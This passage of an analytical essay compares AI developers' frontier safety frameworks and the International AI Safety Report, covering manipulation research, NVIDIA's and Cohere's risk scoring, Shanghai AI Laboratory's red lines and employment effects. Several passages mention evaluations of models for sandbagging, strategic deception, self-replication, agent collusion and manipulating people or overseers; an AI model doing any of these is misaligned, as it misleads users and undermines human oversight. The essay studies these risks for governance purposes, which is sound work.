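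The report may have influenced the developers that published later, but a simpler explanation is that they copied their risk categories from earlier frameworks. METR had proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic and OpenAI had supplied working examples by the time other companies promised at the Seoul summit to write their own. According to METR, the three most common dangers in the frameworks are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and the later documents mostly use variations of that list.

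Changes that companies made after May 2024 are a better test, because by then a developer could have adjusted its categories to match the Report's. Anthropic's policy has a changelog that explains many of its revisions. In October 2024 the company stopped treating autonomous replication as a threshold that would automatically trigger stronger safeguards, because it had decided that this ability, at the level it had first set, did not justify them. It also added a threshold for AI research, because rapid advances might outpace the company's ability to evaluate new risks. In March 2025 it added one for models that could help the weapons programmes of states with moderate resources.

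Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 for a different reason. It had earlier committed to keep the risk from its own models at an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It came to think that the world might be less safe if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. These reasons come from the company's experience and its view of the competition, and the changelog does not mention the Report. In the same month, Bengio and colleagues wrote that evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks was growing, but the new policy has no threshold for cyberattacks.

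Developers' influence on the Report is easier to see. Bengio and colleagues list 18 companies that reviewed a draft of the 2026 edition. Eight of them are among the 12 developers with frameworks: Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI. The other four developers, Amazon, Magic, NVIDIA and xAI, are not on the list. The Report depends on developers for some of its evidence, though nothing suggests that companies chose which risks it covers. Its finding that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks relies on the companies' own security analyses. Its concern about biological weapons is based partly on the fact that several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop such weapons. Its chapter on risk management describes the frameworks in detail.

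Lawmakers have borrowed from the developers as well. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. OpenAI then wrote its governance framework to comply with the rules in California and Europe. Some ideas about which risks matter have therefore passed from companies into law and back to companies. The Report might also influence developers through the law, since it is written for policymakers, but its influence would be hard to separate from that of the frameworks.

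A common origin would explain much of the remaining overlap. The Bletchley Declaration named similar dangers in 2023, and the people who write about these subjects often work together. Malcolm Murray, who led a chapter of the 2026 edition, works at SaferAI, a nonprofit that reviewed the draft and has graded the developers' frameworks.

### How SaferAI graded the choice of risks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all 12 developers on 65 criteria. The criteria come from a scheme that adapts risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power to AI. They cover how a developer identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs this process. Each of these four areas counts for a quarter of the total. A developer scores 0% on a criterion if its framework does not mention the subject and 100% if it meets the highest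 possible standard. Firm commitments score better than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher made the first assessment for most criteria and another for governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

The overall scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A developer that matched the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an unrealistic standard can't fully explain the low scores. Scores for identifying risks were lower still, with a median of 16%, and OpenAI scored highest with 32%.

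Within that area, developers did best at classifying known risks. OpenAI scored 63% on this criterion and Google DeepMind 43%. Stelling and colleagues praise OpenAI for dividing autonomy into narrower risks, including sandbagging (a model hiding what it can do) and undermining safeguards. They describe these risks as tracked, but none is among OpenAI's three tracked categories, so the score may be somewhat too high.

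Developers rarely explained why they left risks out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% on this criterion. OpenAI and Meta state criteria for including a risk but do not explain how the risks they exclude fail to meet them. Cohere says it excludes autonomy and self-replication because research on how likely they are is still immature.

Developers scored worst on identifying kinds of risk that they do not already track, and none scored above 10% for having a process to do so. Amazon and G42 suggest that red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for emerging ones, but none of the three sets out to discover new categories of risk.

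These scores measure what companies have written down, which can differ from what they do. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, even though the company had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. They also disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than frameworks, gives them 5% and 20%. The study scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so its results for Anthropic are out of date.

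Stelling and colleagues suggest that a complete framework would cover four areas: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and machine learning research. Google DeepMind is the only developer whose framework covers all four. None of the four is systemic in the Report's sense, so the checklist gives developers no reason to consider the labour market or human autonomy. Stelling and colleagues are stricter than the developers about how to manage risks, but they largely agree with them about which risks belong in a framework.

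The low marks for finding new risks are more relevant to the systemic risks, because a company that regularly looked beyond its existing categories would at least have to consider them. The newest frameworks partly address this. Anthropic now promises to publish regular risk reports that state its criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess. OpenAI will review its governance framework at least once a year in light of changes in the law, new model capabilities, incidents and industry practice. Either company could include the latest edition of the Report in its review and explain which of the listed risks it had decided not to track, and why. This would take little work, and it would give outsiders reasons that most frameworks leave out.

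## Manipulation, which some frameworks track and OpenAI dropped

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025. That September, Google DeepMind added the same risk to its own categories under the name "harmful manipulation". Both companies explained their reasoning, so this case shows more clearly than most what criteria a risk must meet before a developer will track it.

### Why manipulation fits more than one group

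Manipulation means influencing people without their full awareness or understanding, whereas rational persuasion relies on honest arguments that people can weigh for themselves. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about how to tell the two apart in practice.

The Report places manipulation under malicious use, which fits the plainest cases, such as a fraudster using a chatbot to talk someone into sending money or a political group using one to spread extremist views. But manipulation can also occur when nobody intends it, and those cases look more like malfunctions. Developers often train models on users' ratings, and users may rate flattery above an unwelcome truth, so the training can reward a model for manipulating them. Products optimised for engagement can also reinforce harmful beliefs or foster emotional dependence.

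If manipulative AI content becomes common, people may also lose confidence in news and messages, including genuine ones. This loss would be systemic in the Report's sense because no single message or model would cause it. Manipulation is also linked to loss of control, since a model could use it to get around the people overseeing it. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on deliberate misuse, but they consider much of the evidence relevant to the other routes.

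### What the experiments found

In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers ask people how strongly they agree with a statement, show them AI-generated text or let them talk to a chatbot, and then ask again. The largest experiment that Bengio and colleagues tabulate, by Kobi Hackenburg and others, had 76,977 participants, and AI shifted their views on policy issues by about 12 percentage points. In another, with 25,982 participants, arguments written by AI moved opinions by 9 points and those written by humans by 8.

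The same ability can do good. In a study of 2,190 people, a three-turn conversation with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points, and the effect lasted at least two months.

Larger models persuade better, but the gain is modest. Hackenburg's team compared 17 models and estimated that each tenfold increase in training compute made a model about 1.8 points more persuasive. The team found that the number of facts in a model's answers mattered more than the model's size or whether it tailored its arguments to the listener. This makes manipulation harder to distinguish from honest argument, especially since researchers do not yet know whether AI is as good at convincing people of false claims as of true ones.

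Evidence from outside the laboratory is much weaker. AI companies that investigated influence operations that had used their models found little sign that the content was widely shared. Only about 1% of the content that social media sites flag as misleading counts as AI-generated. One reason may be that experimenters have a guaranteed audience, while propagandists have to win one, which often costs more than writing the message. People also hear competing views in ordinary life and have more to lose by believing something false. Still, AI can persuade in real situations. By one estimate, consumer complaints written with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation than those written without it.

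Research since the Report has strengthened the laboratory evidence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which AI was more persuasive than political consultants and people who were paid for succeeding. The Report had found that AI matched experts only at writing static text.

Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, also ran nine studies in which 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India made decisions about public policy, investments or dietary supplements. A third read cards that favoured one side, and the rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one side. The researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in half of these conversations and not to deceive anyone in the other half. Afterwards, participants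 could act on their views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

On public policy, the model changed minds more often than the cards and got more people to agree to sign a petition, but it did not significantly increase donations. It also did better than the cards on investments, where more people staked money on their choice. Its results on supplements were mixed. When the researchers had not told it to manipulate, it was worse than the cards at strengthening views people already leaned towards.

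Manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of the model's answers on public policy when the researchers asked for them and in 8.8% when they did not. Yet the extra tactics did not make the model significantly more persuasive on that subject. A developer therefore cannot measure the effect of these tactics by counting them in transcripts. It has to test the model on people, probably in more than one country, since the results from India differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

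These studies share a basic weakness. Akbulut and colleagues counted any change of belief or behaviour as a success for the model, whether it came from a trick or a good argument. For ethical reasons, they also used invented funds and supplements, and small sums of money. King (2026) cautions in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, a summary of the research, that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere.

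### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI's beta framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, and rated each on a scale from low to critical. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework entirely. It also stopped tracking nuclear and radiological threats, but made them a "research category", for which it continues to develop threat models and tests.

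OpenAI gave two reasons for dropping persuasion. It said that persuasion did not fit the framework's criteria, which require a risk of severe harm, and that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Even very effective political manipulation would probably be hard to classify as severe harm under this definition, because a campaign that swung a national election might injure nobody, and any estimate of its economic cost would be open to dispute.

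OpenAI relies on other measures in place of the category. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, rules out using its products to manipulate political views, and its usage policies restrict political campaigning and lobbying. The company investigates misuse, including influence operations. It also sits on the steering committee of C2PA, a group that develops standards for recording where media comes from, and has supported state bills on the subject in Florida and California.

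Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its own usage rules. Krishna thought it was not yet clear how this would work in politics.

OpenAI at least listed the change in a change log and defended it, whereas Stelling and colleagues found that developers had weakened some of their commitments without clear justification. But the replacement measures lack the if-then structure of a tracked category. OpenAI no longer promises to test each major new model for persuasiveness, and no result would oblige it to delay a release. The remaining protection depends partly on the Model Spec, which OpenAI can rewrite, as it did in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice.

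OpenAI was still applying the April 2025 version in September 2026, so manipulation was not a tracked category. It has returned only in the governance framework that OpenAI wrote for regulators, after the EU's code of practice had included it. OpenAI defines manipulation there as "the strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives election interference as an example. The company sets three tiers for each of the other risks in the document but none for manipulation, and it says that monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand.

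### How Google DeepMind wrote its threshold

Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, with version 3.0. Version 3.1, from April 2026, is the newest that Google DeepMind lists, and it keeps the threshold. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must result from people's interactions with the model, and it must be reasonable to expect additional harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI.

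Google would have to review a safety case before the general release of a model that reached the threshold. A safety case is a structured argument that the model's safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Google also recommends protecting such a model from theft by insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Version 3.1 raised the recommended level of security, but Google advises against much costlier security because harm from manipulation develops relatively slowly and society can defend itself.

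Google still calls the threshold exploratory and may change it substantially. The wording does not define how large a change of belief is "substantial" or how much harm is "severe", which leaves the company considerable room for judgement. Version 3.1 introduced lower thresholds for significant but less than severe harm from weapons and from misaligned models, but it has none for manipulation.

When Google announced the category, a representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests with human participants. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the tests, for which the company recruited 610 people in Britain through an online platform. One group talked to the model, which had instructions to persuade them and a set of manipulative techniques it could use, while a control group read flashcards with common arguments. Google compared how much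 opinions changed in each group and how many people were willing to sign a petition or donate to a cause.

Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the flashcards on most measures, but not significantly more effective than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used manipulative tactics more often than the older model, but did not gain more influence from them. Google concluded that the new model was not close to the threshold. Outside testers sent it about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy and found few overtly harmful answers.

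The Report does not appear to have prompted the new category. Its 2025 edition already had a section on the manipulation of public opinion, but Google does not name the Report as a source for its framework. It names guidance from the UK government, METR and the industry's Frontier Model Forum, along with Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks. Akbulut and colleagues cite the 2026 edition as a sign of growing public interest in manipulation, but the threshold was already in place by then.

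### Why the same risk led to two decisions

OpenAI and Google both regard research on manipulation as immature and expect society to provide part of the defence. For these reasons, OpenAI chose to handle the risk outside its framework, while Google chose to ask for less costly security.

Developers differ on whether it helps to test the model itself. Some evidence supports OpenAI's position. If reaching an audience is harder than writing a message, a company may learn more by watching for coordinated accounts than by measuring how persuasive its model is. A model that talks people out of conspiracy theories would also score high on a persuasion test, so the company can't tell from the score alone whether the model is dangerous.

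But monitoring begins only after release, and a developer cannot monitor copies of an open-weight model that people have downloaded or a closed model that someone has stolen. Testing before release can reveal a sudden jump in ability from one model to the next, even if it cannot predict how much harm would follow. A developer can use both methods, as Google does. OpenAI's reasons for monitoring are good, but they do not explain why it stopped requiring tests.

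Google could track manipulation because it reduced a broad social problem to something that one model might do to one person in a conversation. The company can test for that in an experiment with a control group and repeat the test on each new model. Google could also describe the result as severe harm without measuring it in deaths or dollars. OpenAI could have run the same experiment just as easily, but under its definition of severity, the results could not have triggered any category.

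### What the threshold leaves out

Google had to leave out much of what the Report discusses under manipulation to write a workable threshold. Its framework classes manipulation as a form of misuse, so it covers people who exploit a model to do harm. A companion app that flatters users to keep them talking might change their beliefs considerably, but it falls outside the framework because it has no malicious user. The test also leaves out the commercial pressure behind such an app, because the researchers decide what the model should argue for.

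Google also distinguishes harm in the process of manipulation from harm in its outcome. Someone who makes a sound investment because a chatbot frightened them has lost no money, but the chatbot has still bypassed their judgement, which many ethicists consider wrong in itself. Google measures how often its models use such tactics, but because its framework is based on capabilities, only harmful outcomes count towards the threshold.

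The gradual loss of public trust is even harder to fit into a framework. Google mentions damage to democracy among the possible outcomes, and Akbulut and colleagues point out that small harms to individuals could add up to a large one for society. But their experiments measure what people think about a policy or product before and after one conversation, not whether those people later trust their newspaper less or start to doubt genuine recordings of politicians.

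Trust could also decline without any model reaching the threshold. Suppose ten companies each release a model that is slightly more persuasive than a set of flashcards, and people use all ten to write reviews, political messages and appeals for money. Each company could test its own model and correctly report that it was below the threshold. Readers might still stop believing much of what they see, and no company's test would have measured the change. To detect it, researchers would have to follow the same people for years and compare places where AI content is common with places where it is rare. Even then, no developer could tell from the results which model to hold back.

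## The wider lists of NVIDIA, Cohere and Shanghai AI Laboratory

Google could track manipulation because its researchers could test how one model affects one person. Three other developers have moved further from the usual list of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. NVIDIA, the American chipmaker, which also publishes AI models, lists discrimination among their dangers. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, puts discrimination ahead of catastrophes. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, lists systemic risks as a separate category. Naming a danger does not commit a developer to act on it, and the three differ in how much they do about the dangers they name.

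### How NVIDIA scores its models

*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework that NVIDIA has applied since August 2025. At the design stage, the company gives each model a risk score from 1 to 5. Assessors rate the model's intended use, capabilities and autonomy separately, and the highest of the three ratings becomes the model's score.

| Score | Examples that lead to this score | What NVIDIA requires |
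|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retail or entertainment; machine translation | Engineers document evaluation results |
| 2 | Financial services or education; text generation | Engineers document evaluation results |
| 3 | Healthcare, transport or politics; molecule discovery | Engineers document evaluations and safeguards, with periodic review |
| 4 | Defence; biometric identification; autonomous agents under human oversight | A detailed risk assessment and approval by the head of the business unit |
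| 5 | A wide variety of undefined capabilities; agents that act without user approval | A detailed risk assessment and approval by an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee |

Ordinary safeguards do not lower the score. Perception software for a self-driving car keeps a score of 3 even if it works perfectly. However, NVIDIA can lower a score by restricting what a model does, for example by testing a level 5 model under well-defined conditions and then blocking its use outside those conditions.

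The detailed assessment gives each hazard its own score, from 1 to 64:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 to 4, and each of the other factors is 0.5, 1 or 2. Suppose a hiring tool often marks down applicants from one ethnic group. The harm is frequent (4) and permanent (2), but it builds up gradually (0.5). It is hard to detect (1) and occurs at an even rate (1). The score is 4 × (2 + 0.5) × (1 + 1), or 20. If the same harm happened all at once, it would score 32.

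The formula therefore ranks slow harms below sudden ones, which lowers the ranking of most risks that the Report calls systemic. It partly offsets this by giving hidden faults more weight. Discrimination is often hidden, because a rejected applicant rarely sees how a tool treated others. But the formula has no term for the number of people harmed, so discrimination against ten applicants can score the same as discrimination against ten million. This is odd in a framework that lists discrimination "at scale" as a hazard.

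NVIDIA uses these scores mainly to compare hazards and weigh trade-offs, and Simkin and colleagues write that the exact figure for a single risk offers little insight. Their own example supports this, since disinformation scores 49, which the formula cannot produce (the nearest possible score is 48). In the same example, blocking toxic prompts, limiting the rate of requests and watermarking the output reduce the score to 5. Someone who downloads a model and runs it privately can avoid at least the first two controls, and NVIDIA accepts that it has fewer ways to reduce risk once a model is available for download.

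### What discrimination triggers at NVIDIA

NVIDIA names four hazards that frontier models may present: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; persuasion and manipulation, including influence operations; and discrimination at scale. It drew up the list through its own risk analysis and checked it against existing literature. For the list, it cites a UK government paper, a page by OpenAI and a paper from a Georgetown University research centre, all from 2023. NVIDIA does not cite the Report anywhere in the framework.

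Three of NVIDIA's four hazards match risks that OpenAI tracked in December 2023. OpenAI's fourth risk was model autonomy, which NVIDIA instead uses as a criterion for its first score.

NVIDIA suggests looking for these hazards with public benchmarks, including BBQ and BOLD for biased language and TruthfulQA for false or misleading content. These benchmarks only approximate the harms on the list. A model could avoid biased wording and still rank women's résumés below men's. A model that states falsehoods may not persuade anyone, which is why Google runs experiments with people. Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that few benchmarks target frontier risks directly. NVIDIA also uses red-teaming by human experts and runs Garak, an automated vulnerability scanner, before release.

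NVIDIA sets no threshold on BBQ or BOLD for holding back a model. The company's obligations depend on the score from 1 to 5, and evidence of bias changes none of the three criteria behind it. A simple tool for sorting loan applications would probably score 2, so its engineers would only have to document their evaluations, although discrimination in lending can do serious damage. A model with undefined capabilities would go to the independent committee whether or not it discriminates. The committee could reject a biased model, but the framework does not define an unacceptable level of bias.

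Some of NVIDIA's provisions come closer to a trigger. The company links each level to a maximum permissible harm, although it gives no figures, and it repeats the risk assessment if a hazard occurs with high frequency or severity. METR counts NVIDIA among the eight developers with conditions for halting development, but not among the nine with capability thresholds. NVIDIA therefore names discrimination as a hazard and has some tests for it, but does not treat it as a tracked category.

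The list also applies more narrowly than it seems to. NVIDIA defines a frontier model as one that exceeds the most advanced existing models, and in August 2025 it was not developing any. For its other products, the company records its findings in model cards. In the card for *RIVA Punctuation*, a small single-purpose model, the field for measures against unwanted bias is filled in with "None". A punctuation model may not need any, so this is weak evidence about NVIDIA's larger models, but it shows that engineers can complete the field without having taken any measures.

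### Why Cohere puts everyday harms first

Cohere (2025) published version 1.0 of its Secure AI Frontier Model Framework that February. The company considers two kinds of risk, malicious use and harmful outputs in ordinary use, and judges each potential harm by its likelihood and severity in a business setting. It gives four examples.

| Potential harm | Example | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
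| Discriminatory outcome | Summarising résumés for hiring managers | High | High |
| Insecure code | Writing code for a company's developers | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Child sexual exploitation and abuse | Prompting a writing assistant for abusive stories | Low | Very high |
| Malware | Prompting a model for code to use in a cybercrime | Low | High to very high |

Cohere starts from the tasks that its customers give a model and asks what is likely to go wrong, whereas most developers start from the worst outcomes and ask whether a model could cause one. As a result, discrimination comes first in Cohere's table, while radiological and nuclear weapons, autonomy and self-replication appear only where the company explains why it does not concentrate on them. Cohere also counts excessive caution as a possible source of discrimination, because a model that refuses more often to summarise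 résumés in languages other than English puts the people who wrote them at a disadvantage.

Cohere has several reasons for this order. A large body of research documents discriminatory outputs, while studies of catastrophic capabilities, in its view, often lack clear threat models or developed methods. Research on biological risks, for example, looks mainly at access to information and ignores the other steps between reading about a pathogen and using it. It also doesn't systematically compare language models with other sources, such as the internet. Cohere therefore concentrates on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". Its customers also restrict what employees may do with the software, which makes malicious use less likely than in a public chatbot, where Cohere acknowledges that the same models would have a different risk profile.

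These were reasonable objections in February 2025, and other developers have taken the need for comparison seriously. METR quotes OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities, which compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. Microsoft places a model at its lowest level for biological and chemical weapons if the model offers only information that is already public. A well-worded threshold gives researchers the right question to test, though it doesn't make the underlying research sound.

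The argument has weakened since then, especially on hacking. Cohere rates malware as unlikely because of its customers' controls, but OpenAI has since placed its model Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Cohere's models are probably less likely than OpenAI's to reach a dangerous level first, but a framework limited to what is observable today cannot prepare for a danger that appears suddenly in a new model. Cohere also applies its own standard somewhat inconsistently. It includes child abuse material, which it considers unlikely, because the harm is so severe, and the same reasoning would favour including biological weapons.

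Cohere's commercial interests favour the same priorities as its reading of the evidence. Its customers may break the law if they make discriminatory decisions, and they have little reason to ask a supplier about self-replication. Cohere (2025) presented the framework as part of a focus on "real-world risks" and the needs of business customers. In a later guide, Cohere (2025) called safety in generative AI a "chimera" that combines long-standing work on fairness, misinformation and content moderation with ideas of morality inspired by fears of artificial general intelligence. The company has sided with the older research, and its ranking may still be right for a firm that sells software to human resources departments.

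### Cohere's rule for launching a model

Cohere commits to more action on discrimination than NVIDIA does. It evaluates new versions on benchmarks such as BOLD, which tests for biased language, and publishes the results. It considers a model ready to launch when tests show "no significant regressions" from previous versions, and it investigates and mitigates any decline before deployment. The chief scientist makes the final decision on whether a product is safe enough to release.

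Cohere's rule barely meets the definition of a tracked category, because the level that triggers a response moves with each release. If every earlier version treated one group unfairly, a new version could treat that group just as unfairly and still pass. Several small declines, none significant alone, could also add up unless Cohere compared the newest model with the oldest. The rule also offers little protection against new abilities, because a model could become far better at writing malware without doing worse on any existing test.

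Cohere has limited means of finding out what happens after release. Customers can run its models on their own premises, where the company has no access to their data. If a hiring tool were turning away good applicants, the evidence would be in the employer's hiring records, which only the employer could check. Cohere advises customers on testing and expects them to monitor their own systems, so its framework covers the model more thoroughly than the hiring decisions made with it.

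Both companies list discrimination, but this doesn't make their lists systemic in the Report's sense, because the Report's earlier editions treated bias as a malfunction. Discrimination can still become a problem for society when many employers rely on the same tool, and both companies mention discrimination on this scale. But an engineer can trace it to one model and try to correct it, which makes it easier to test for than job losses or a gradual loss of autonomy.

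### Systemic risks in the Shanghai framework

Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance. Its four domains are misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. The laboratory describes systemic risks as those that emerge from the widespread deployment of general-purpose AI, beyond the risks that individual models pose directly. It traces them to "mismatches between AI technology and existing social, economic, and institutional frameworks".

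The first half of this definition nearly matches the Report's, while the second half is closer to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective. The laboratory also defines loss of control much as the Report does, as a situation with "no clear path to regaining control", and divides it into active and passive forms. Developers are unlikely to arrive at such similar definitions by chance, though they could separately conclude that biological weapons are dangerous. This is the best sign so far that a developer drew partly on the Report for its categories, although the wording could have reached the laboratory through other researchers.

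Concordia knows the Report. In November 2026 it published a companion framework for open-weight models with Z.AI, a Chinese developer with roots at Tsinghua University. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites both full editions of the Report. It cites the 2026 edition for, among other things, the view that threat modelling and risk taxonomies are the most established ways of identifying risks. Bengio also took part in a safety forum in Shanghai in the summer of 2026, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

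The Shanghai framework uses red and yellow lines to link risks to actions. A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards. The results place a model in a green, yellow or red zone. For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues recommend full release in the green zone, restricted or staged release in the yellow zone and no release in the red zone.

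Z.AI has already used staged release for its model GLM-5.3, citing dual-use risks. It let vetted security partners evaluate the model first, then widened access, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

Version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework appeared in July 2026. The red lines that Tse and colleagues list from it cover cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation, and loss of control. None covers accidents or systemic risks, so by that list, displacing workers or making a whole industry dependent on one supplier would not put a model in the red zone.

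The companion framework leaves out systemic risks and loss of control. Tse and colleagues explain that there is no substantial evidence that open-weight release worsens either one more than proprietary release does, and they promise to add them if such evidence emerges. This is a sensible rule for a document about the additional effects of openness, but it gives little indication of how large the systemic risks of AI are in general.

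The companion framework does discuss effects of this kind, but as benefits of openness or as accidents. The benefits include competition with a few rich firms and better access for developing countries, which are the opposites of two systemic risks in the Report's 2025 edition. The accidents include flaws that spread from a few base models to many applications and cause them to fail together. The framework therefore treats wide deployment of open models as both a social benefit and a source of technical failure.

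Tse and colleagues also add "societal resilience" to the factors that determine a threshold. A model that is too dangerous for one society may be acceptable in another with, for example, better cybersecurity or mandatory screening of DNA orders. This brings institutions into the assessment, much as Dobbe wanted. But Tse and colleagues use resilience to judge how much misuse and how many accidents a society can absorb, and do not ask how AI affects the institutions themselves.

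### What the laboratory actually tested

The laboratory tests models in seven areas, which it set out in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) and lists on its website. For cyber offence, models attempt hacking challenges and autonomous attacks. For biological and chemical risks, they answer questions about hazardous knowledge and troubleshoot laboratory protocols. For persuasion, they try to change the opinions of people or other models in conversation. Other tests cover dishonesty under pressure and sandbagging, uncontrolled AI research, and models' ability and tendency to copy themselves. For multi-agent fraud, the laboratory examines collusion in simulated social systems.

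Only multi-agent fraud is close to being a systemic risk, because the danger arises from interactions among many agents and might not appear in a test of one agent. Even so, fraud is a crime with victims and perpetrators, and a group of colluding agents could commit it without being widely used. Testing for such fraud does not measure effects on employment or market concentration.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the assessment in February in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. A summary of that update, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, lists five areas: cyber offence, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. The list no longer includes multi-agent fraud or biological and chemical risks. The laboratory surely still considers biological and chemical risks important, so their omission may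 reflect limited time more than a change of view. Either way, the newer assessment has no test that bears on systemic risks.

Concordia's own monitoring has the same gap. Its platform tracks models from 15 leading developers for cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. Although Concordia helped to name systemic risks as a class, it measures much the same dangers as American developers do.

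Chinese standards-setters have gone somewhat further in their written guidance. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, includes a class of "secondary" risks from AI and a section on safeguards against them in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). It gives guidance to organisations that deploy and operate AI as well as to those that build it. A standards body can address all of these groups, whereas a laboratory's red lines apply to the release of a model.

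### Breadth, precision and outside ratings

The industry defends short lists by arguing that the frameworks were never meant to cover every risk. Many developers already have policies for a broad range of risks, and Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes the frameworks as an additional layer of scrutiny for the most severe ones. Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* follows this approach, covering chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. The only addition to the list in Meta's earlier framework is loss of control, which developers commonly track.

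Developers can be more precise with a short list because they can study each threat closely, design tests for it and decide in advance how to respond to each result. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), which compares these frameworks with international risk management standards, lists predefined risks, capability thresholds and evaluation triggers among the frameworks' concrete mechanisms. But a developer that starts from a fixed list may never look for dangers outside it.

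Outside ratings mostly reward precision. Cohere came last in the assessment by Stelling and colleagues, whose four recommended areas include neither discrimination nor systemic risks. Breadth does earn some credit. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) shows the weights in an earlier use of SaferAI's criteria. Identifying risks counts for 25% of the total score, and classifying known risks makes up 40% of that share. Half of this 40% is for covering the risks in the literature, so breadth is worth at most 5% of the total. Justifying what a developer leaves out is worth another 5%. Cohere explains why it sets catastrophic risks aside, but Stelling and colleagues gave it no more than 10% on that criterion.

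Raters look for thresholds, commitments to halt and security plans, all of which a framework can lack whichever risks it covers. Cohere's low score therefore does not show that it chose the wrong risks. Removing discrimination from its list would not add any of the features that raters look for.

Discrimination could be a precise category. A developer could give a model thousands of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name, measure the gap in its ratings between groups, and refuse to release any model whose gap exceeded a fixed limit. The test would not capture every form of unfairness, and people would argue about the limit. But the limit would stay the same from one release to the next, which neither NVIDIA's scores nor Cohere's comparison with its previous model can guarantee.

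## Job losses tested against the criteria for tracking a risk

A developer can test one model for discrimination and set a fixed limit, even if none has done so. This is harder to do for job losses. They are the only one of the Report's original six systemic risks that still has its own section in the 2026 edition, but no developer's framework tracks them. OpenAI and Meta have published the criteria a risk must meet before they track it, so anyone can check which ones job losses don't meet.

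### What the employment studies found

Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones are highly exposed to general-purpose AI. "Exposed" means that AI can perform or complement some of the tasks in a job, so an exposed worker may become unemployed, earn more or work faster. In December 2024, 30% of American workers used this kind of AI, and about six months later 46% did. By another measure, use in the United States ranges from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture.

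Effects on total employment were hard to find in the data available when the 2026 edition appeared. In Denmark, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. In the 2025 version of their paper, they found no significant effect on pay or hours and could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

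The clearest signs of harm concern young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied records from the largest payroll company in the United States. In August 2025 they reported a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, after allowing for shocks that hit particular firms. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar decline. A British study that Bengio and colleagues review found that highly exposed firms slowed hiring after the release of ChatGPT, especially for junior positions.

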